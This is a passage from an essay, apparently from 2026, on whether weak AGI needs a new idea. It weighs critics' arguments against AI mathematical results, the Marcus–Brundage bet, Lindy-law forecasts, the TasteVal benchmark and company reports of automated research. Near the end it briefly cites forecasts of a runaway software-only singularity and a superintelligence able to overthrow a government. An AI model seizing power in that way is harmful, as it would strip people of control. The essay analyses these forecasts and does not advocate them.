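He also argued that models which write one token at a time cannot be reliable over long stretches. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error in 10,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time, but a 100,000-token answer only about once in 22,000 attempts. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) describes how Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis in a day and a half, using about 60 subagents and 31 million output tokens. By LeCun's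 formula, a 50% chance of success at that length would require fewer than one error in 45 million tokens. The formula fails because it assumes that a model never recovers from a wrong step, whereas reasoning models often do.

His case is stronger for robots. In 2025 Meta published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of video and then only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This supports LeCun's view that prediction from video is useful, but the method is now published, so anyone who extends it in 2027 could call the work engineering. Weak AGI also doesn't require a robot unless the definition includes physical tasks.

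### Symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack explicit symbols. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 guesses the rule and copies 1011 correctly. The network output 1010, because training had only pushed its last digit towards 0. The person uses a rule about a variable, "whatever comes in goes out", whereas the network had learned to produce each digit separately. Marcus concludes that reliable intelligence requires neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, variables and records.

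Marcus predicts that systems without this will keep inventing facts and failing in unfamiliar situations. At the end of 2025, he forecast in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that work on neurosymbolic methods and world models would increase.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports Marcus. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) points out that Claude depended on Lean, a symbolic program that checks every step of a proof, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. That system was a hybrid. But a language model that calls a proof checker is an ordinary scaffold with an ordinary tool, and both were available well before 2026. If this is all Marcus means by neurosymbolic AI, weak AGI can still be an engineering problem even if he is right that it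 needs symbols.

His argument that an idea is missing depends on the stronger claim that symbols have to be built into the model itself. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 makes that claim harder to defend. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the disproof came from a straightforward query to a chatbot. Mathematicians then checked the argument by reading it.

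### Learning like a brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, thinks current systems lack the brain's method of learning altogether. He argues in his essays that the outer part of the brain runs one fairly simple learning algorithm, and that older parts steer it with inborn drives such as hunger and curiosity. People invented language, farming and science this way, with nobody to copy. Language models start from the written record of those inventions, so Byrnes regards most of their ability as imitation. He expects them to level off on work that requires developing many new concepts over months, like the lidar design raised as an objection to Ngo's measure. He then expects a system with a more brain-like algorithm to overtake them, possibly with much less computing power.

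Nobody has built such a system, so that part of the prediction is untested. The part about levelling off looks weaker than it did. Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, says he chose the ideas to combine and the setting to work in, and that Claude went far ahead of him near the end. Byrnes could reply that an expert steered the work for months, and that Claude started with most of published number theory.

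But his argument works much better against superintelligence than against weak AGI. It took many generations and billions of people to invent farming and science. An ordinary adult learns almost everything she knows from others rather than inventing it, so a machine that does the same can still count as weak AGI.

### Posing problems

A fifth view is that machines only finish problems that people have already set up for them. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, lists what people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the network design, the choice of problem and the wording of the prompt. In this account, the machine only adjusts its weights. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and argues that a system with so much of it cannot be generally intelligent.

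The list is fairly accurate about training, but it leaves out what a model does afterwards. An agent repairing a program decides for itself which files to open and what to try next. People also owe a lot to evolution, parents and schools, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them.

Roitblat's more specific argument concerns insight problems, where no step seems to bring the answer closer until someone sees the problem differently. One example asks whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, leaving 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of that colour remain and 32 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes cannot cover the board. Roitblat predicted that models could repeat insights they had read about but could not solve an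 insight problem with no known answer.

### An insight about points in the plane

The unit distance problem is a good test of that prediction. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement he found was a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, two points are √65 apart if they differ by 1 in one direction and 8 in the other, or by 4 and 7, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. Counting every direction, a point far from the edges has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives about 8*n* pairs one unit apart, since each pair involves two points.

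Some distances do better. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and multiplying by further primes of the right kind doubles the neighbours each time:

| Squared distance | Factors | Neighbours per point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

Each new prime is larger than the last, so each doubling needs a much bigger grid. The number of neighbours therefore grows without limit, but eventually more slowly than *n*⁰·⁰¹ or any other fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could improve on the grid by a fixed power of *n*, and for 80 years most mathematicians believed him.

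The primes help because they can be factored using complex numbers. With *i* as the square root of −1, 5 is (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and combining such factors in different ways produces the different neighbours. OpenAI's model replaced the numbers behind the grid with a family of larger number systems, which have many more factors available and whose numbers still have places in the plane. Each step up the family multiplies the number of points by a roughly fixed amount and the number of neighbours by another. If those amounts were, say, 1,000 and 1.1 (invented figures), the neighbours would grow as about *n*⁰·⁰¹⁴, because 1,000⁰·⁰¹⁴ is about 1.1. The conjecture is false because the power is fixed, even though it is tiny.

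Number theorists have known since the 1960s that suitable families exist, but using them to place points in a plane was new. One mathematician quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* said that number theory had proved far more relevant to such questions than people had suspected, and expected specialists to try it on other problems in geometry. This result can be called a recombination of known material, but so can the chessboard argument, which combines colouring with counting. Roitblat's prediction was clear enough to test, and it was proved wrong in about 15 months.

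His point about posing problems has held up better. People posed the unit distance problem and the other famous problems that AI settled in 2026. But a weak AGI needs only the everyday version of this ability, such as noticing that it could make money when a customer offers $100 for $15 worth of drinks.

### The Jacobian and Riemann results

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture, from 1939, is about rules that turn a list of numbers into a new list using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule can be undone near each point, and the conjecture was that another rule of the same kind would then undo it everywhere.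 The mathematician Terence Tao noted that people can verify the counterexample very quickly but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

In November Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. They released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all of it through Lean and then checked the parts that the theorems depend on with a second, independently written program. Neither check found an error, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

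Few people so far understand the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts its length at 60,000 pages. Marcus gives 250,000, but Alpöge later said that figure was a joke. People can understand some AI proofs, though. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October human experts worked through a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and that a mathematician called its implications "staggering".

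Marcus called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it was a sign of AGI, partly because Alpöge guided Claude for months, which an AGI would not have needed. He is right about this proof, but other results needed much less help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for over 50 years, after little more than encouragement not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 035* that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

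His better reason is that mathematics, unlike medicine or business, is easy to check. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an impressive use of brute force that didn't lead to much else. The comparison is weak in one respect, since Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers letters. But his point about checking fits the fact that AI has done better at mathematics than at running a shop.

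Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a very different conclusion from the same fact. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", which includes improving AI itself. There is already some support for this in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on programming jobs that take people years or decades, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it forecast success only on jobs that take people hours or days.

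The lack of an automatic checker doesn't show that an idea is missing, however, because people can grade work that programs can't. Developers have trained models on human ratings for years, although this is slower and more expensive than automatic grading, and people make mistakes. The critics need evidence that this method stops working however much developers spend on it. An ordinary adult can usually tell whether a system booked the right train or summarised a meeting accurately, so the lack of an automatic checker matters less for the one-hour tasks that would define very weak AGI than for scientific research.

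The mathematical results don't prove that weak AGI has arrived either, because a system can prove theorems and still fail at ordinary jobs. They mainly refute claims that current methods can never produce original ideas. Some doubters have accepted this. The mathematician Daniel Litt had bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and conceded in 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Planned Obsolescence had made a similar prediction in January, and its *Hurtling through 2026* says that by the summer the prediction had probably failed, though less clearly than it first seemed.

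### What AI researchers said in 2025

People who think an idea is missing often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Some of the 76% may have doubted scaling without believing that an idea is missing. Someone who, like Seth Herd, puts more hope in added memory and planning than in larger models could also have answered "unlikely", because adding these is not simply scaling up. The question also asked about AGI, which most respondents probably took to mean something at least as capable as a person, so we can learn little about weak AGI from their answers. The survey is also old for this field. Reasoning models had been public for about six months when AAAI published it.

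Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group the same question since. A better question would be whether a team limited to methods already published could pass a specified test by a set date and within a set budget.

### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

In December 2024 Marcus also committed himself to a test by making a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to break even. When Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was new, its 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance.

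The right-hand column below is an informal assessment, since the judges will decide only after the deadline.

| Task | Level | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Ordinary adult | Plausible, but needs a proper trial |
| Do the same for a new novel | Ordinary adult | Plausible; a novel fits easily in a context window |
| Write obituaries of newspaper quality with nothing invented | Ordinary adult | Plausible with web search; invented facts remain a risk |
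| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Strong on ARC-AGI-3's small games; fast, complex games are less certain |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Expert | Plausible if software checks the citations |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Uncertain; agents still fail many complex programming tasks |
| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Exceptional | No clear success |
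| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | Exceptional | No clear success |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Exceptional | Mathematical results come closest |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a program can check | Exceptional | Very probably feasible |

The last task originally covered any proof in the mathematical literature. After Litt objected, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rely mostly on already formalised results, and the AI must get all 20 right. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that current systems could do this, because its Lean version had to formalise every result the proof used.

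At the end of 2025, Marcus judged that no system had done more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none had done any. The total is probably higher now, but reaching eight will be hard. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work with little or no human involvement, and Brundage needs at least one of them even if AI completes the other seven. He may need the judges to count mathematics as science and to accept that a discovery such as the Navier–Stokes proof involved little enough human help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents worked on that problem, but that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them.

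The rules are otherwise fairly generous. Developers may adapt a system to each task, with up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, as long as they don't use ten completely separate systems. A system could therefore pass while being closer to a set of specialists than most definitions of AGI would allow. Yet hardly any person could pass, since nearly everyone would fail at the book, the screenplay, the discovery and the formal proofs. For weak AGI, the four tasks at the level of an ordinary adult matter most. A system's failure to follow a new film would be much better evidence that an idea is missing than its failure to write an Oscar-winning screenplay.

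## How long a missing idea would take to find

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that weak AGI isn't necessarily decades away, even if the critics are right that it needs an idea nobody has had yet. He sets aside whether language models can become AGI and asks how different from them the first AGI would have to be.

Alexander lists six discoveries that led to today's models and treats them as a family tree. Two chatbots share a recent common ancestor, while a chatbot and a simple network from the 1970s share only a distant one. If AGI needs a new idea, the question is how far back it would branch off. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. The best-known critics don't place the branch much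 further back. Yann LeCun would keep deep learning but drop language models, and Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

Alexander estimates when a change of a given depth will come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If an approach is *a* years old, and the present is equally likely to be any point in its lifetime, the chance that something displaces it within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The Transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally deep change is 3/12, or 25%, within three years, and 50% within nine. For deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander notes that people who trust language models also expect AGI in roughly three to five years. The table applies the same formula to his whole list.

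| Discovery | Date | Chance of an equally deep change within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | 7% | 12% |
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 8% | 14% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 24% | 38% |
| Transformers and language models | 2017 | 36% | 53% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 56% | 71% |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 71% | 83% |

The formula uses only an age, so it gives the same answer for a field with 50 researchers as for one with 50,000. Alexander considers this in his reply to the objection that the easy ideas are found first. He says fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, and the two effects roughly cancel. AI has gained researchers unusually fast and is starting to get help from AI itself, so he expects the next idea sooner than the formula suggests.

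Another objection is that a new idea takes years to become useful. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander answers that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they now own the computers. The reasoning models of 2024 are evidence for this. On most of Epoch AI's measures, they brought an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers could add reasoning to language models they already had. A method that needed different chips, or data that nobody has collected, would take longer to become useful.

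Alexander's last point helps his case less. He expects that if scaling stalls, companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have "lying around", and that one will work. But if a proposal that someone had already worked out were enough to reach weak AGI, then weak AGI would have been an engineering problem all along. The critics claim that the missing idea is one nobody has written down, so it wouldn't be among the proposals companies already have.

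### Counting landmarks

Another way to estimate the wait is to count how often landmarks arrive. Alexander's list has four between 2010 and 2026, or 0.25 a year. If landmarks arrive independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance of none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). Over five years that is *e*^(−1.25), or about 29%, so the chance of at least one is about 71%. The chance of exactly one is 1.25 times 29%, or about 36%, and the chance of two or more is also about 36%.

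These figures look precise, but they change a great deal with the list.

| What counts as a landmark | Number and period | At least one in 5 years | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's list since 2010 | 4 in 16 years | 71% | 36% |
| The same, leaving out deep learning itself | 3 in 16 years | 61% | 24% |
| Only deep learning and the Transformer | 2 in 16 years | 46% | 13% |
| Alexander's full list | 6 in about 75 years | 33% | 6% |
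| A more generous list | 12 in 16 years | 98% | 89% |

Deep learning can reasonably be left out, because the count starts in 2010 precisely because deep learning arrived then, and starting a count at an event makes events look more frequent than they are. The generous list would add residual connections, which made very deep networks trainable, diffusion models, which generate images, and six others of similar importance. Someone who has worked in the field could easily defend all of them. Even if everyone agreed on Alexander's four, they would be too few to fix a rate. Rates from 0.07 to 0.64 a year are reasonably compatible with them, which puts the five-year chance anywhere from 29% to 96%.

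A new landmark might not supply the missing idea. The critics believe that none of the four since 2010 did. If each new landmark had a one-in-five chance of supplying it, useful landmarks would arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year, and the chance of getting one within five years would fall from 71% to 22%. One in five is only a guess, but if the critics are right about the first four, a chance close to 100% would be hard to defend.

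The count is least informative if the missing idea is of a different kind from those on the list. Every idea on the list since 2010 came from people improving deep networks, so the count is decent evidence of how often they find another improvement, but very poor evidence of how long it would take to find the learning algorithm that Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses. Researchers have looked for that algorithm for decades. They have many theories of the cortex, but none yields a program that can do what a cortex does. For an idea like that, the first rows of the Lindy table are probably a better guide than the 71%.

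### Whether developers can buy ideas

All these estimates assume that people will keep finding ideas roughly as they have before. If more funding reliably produced more ideas, finding the missing one would itself be an engineering problem.

This has happened in other fields. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber could make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, but one of his best catalysts was osmium, which is too rare for factory use. Alwin Mittasch's team at the chemical company BASF then ran about 6,500 tests on about 2,500 substances and found a cheap catalyst based on iron. The team could do this because Haber had shown what kind of substance to look for, and because one apparatus could test every candidate.

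*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can direct a search of this sort in its own field. To separate choosing experiments from carrying them out, it has a "researcher", either a model or a person, describe an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent then writes the code, runs it on a single powerful chip and reports the results. The researcher has 40 hours of computing on that chip and 120 hours overall to get the best score.

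The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. The researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about five billion in raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages, with each language counting equally. The pages include about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating every Zulu page more than four times. The researcher has to find out whether that helps more than it hurts, and which pages are junk.

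Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each task became the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

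Measured by the quality of the finished result, regardless of the computing used, models' performance doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up. So models are getting much faster at reaching results that experts can reach, but their best results are improving no faster than before. The second trend probably matters more for finding a missing idea.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submissions against the published literature. Some only tuned a standard recipe, while others combined published parts or changed one of them. None contained a new part, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained no new parts either. Of theirs, 72% were combinations, 20% were tuned recipes and 8% changed a part. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to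 invent much, so the test can't show whether a model lacks the ability to invent or just had no use for it.

It is also unclear how much invention a landmark takes. In a half-finished essay that Patel describes, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Attention, its central mechanism, was already public. Training chatbots on human feedback and training models to reason both combined reinforcement learning with language models. By the standards of *TasteVal*, several of Alexander's landmarks might count as combinations or as changes to one part, and models already produce both on a small scale. But it is easier to see which parts belong together after somebody has combined them, and in 2015 a researcher could have combined attention with hundreds of other things.

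### Choosing the problem

*TasteVal* does not test the ability to decide which problem deserves the 40 hours. Every task came with a goal and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. Those experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

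Anthropic has tried to test more directly how well models choose research problems, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The model must pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort, while guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. The answers also reflect researchers' opinions of the proposals rather than which projects later succeeded.

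The case for automated discovery is seriously limited because a missing idea may not improve any score at first. Cindy Wu, who objected to Patel's forecast, said that most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague aim into a metric that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that AI research already has good metrics, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Both would reward a better language model, and the second might also reward a quite different kind of system. But a new approach often starts out worse than a mature one. Neural networks performed worse than other methods on many tasks for years before 2012, and an automated search that kept only the best-scoring methods would have dropped them.

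### What the companies report

On 6 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, one step up from the intern, by March 2028.

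An outside team from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speedup and was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain it, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

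Neither company's figures show how often anyone has a new idea. They do suggest that testing one now takes much less time. Suppose that 60% of the time it takes to produce a landmark goes on writing code and running experiments, and that AI makes this part five times as fast. The total time falls to 52% of what it was, so landmarks arrive almost twice as often. At 0.5 a year, the chance of at least one in five years rises from 71% to 92%. If people still do the other 40% at their old speed, though, no amount of faster experimenting can make landmarks more than 2.5 times as frequent. (The 60% is invented. Nobody has measured it.)

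### Forecasts that depend on automated research

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts most of this evidence but expects little change in what models are. He thinks researchers who predict their own replacement have been watching AI get very good at infrastructure, such as making thousands of chips work together. He expects AI to become superhuman at infrastructure work within a few years, and to automate research on pretraining in two or three years, at least for the current class of models. He says this will make experiments far easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". In his view, good ideas will be worth more because anyone who has one will be able to test it.

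Lambert's view doesn't imply that a missing idea is far off. Even if a person has to supply it, experiments that are easy to run let that person find out sooner whether it works. Lambert forecasts that the search will speed up without machines doing the imaginative part, and the results from *TasteVal* fit that forecast well so far.

Patel has moved the other way. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He changed his mind because of AI's work in mathematics. He grants that people still have to pose the problems. That is a big gap in mathematics, because mathematicians value understanding more than a long list of settled conjectures. But he thinks tireless searching will be worth more to AI companies than to mathematicians,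 because the companies mostly want whatever makes training work better, whether or not anyone understands why.

He now expects automated research to make about six years' worth of progress, as much as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, in one year. On this view, the critics could be right about what is missing but wrong about the date, because automated research would find it. The argument is sound if a search with good metrics can find the missing idea. The mathematical results are much weaker support if people first have to notice that a whole approach is mistaken, as the Wright brothers did with control.

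Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said that he and the more worried forecasters differ mainly over a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI research through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of computers and data. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear once research is automated. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, is also among the more worried. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

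When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model that Kokotajlo helped build, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better research judgement alone would start a runaway loop rose from 51% to 88%. Both changes depend on their assumption that AI's skill at choosing problems, which nobody has measured, improves as fast as its skill at choosing experiments. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

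Byrnes expects progress to start late and then go very fast. He thinks a brain-like algorithm is missing and expects people to find it, with language models serving as a useful tool, like programming libraries and search engines. But once a system of that kind does anything impressive that language models can't, he thinks superintelligence would need at most about 30 person-years of further research, which 360 people could do in a month. If he is right, watching benchmarks would give hardly any warning. Weak AGI of this new kind would also exist for only a few weeks, in one laboratory, before being surpassed, and perhaps nobody would test it.

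The usual reply is that a weaker version of any method comes first, and that its inventors would combine it with language models to get early results, so the change would happen over years. Chess and Go programs, for example, took many years to go from weak amateur play to beating the best professionals. Byrnes answers that his algorithm might have several essential parts and do little until all of them are in place. Real inventions have followed both patterns, and without an example of the algorithm it's hard to say which one it would follow.

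Nearly all these dates are for superintelligence or the automation of all work, so weak AGI could arrive earlier. Erdil's date is one of the latest, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
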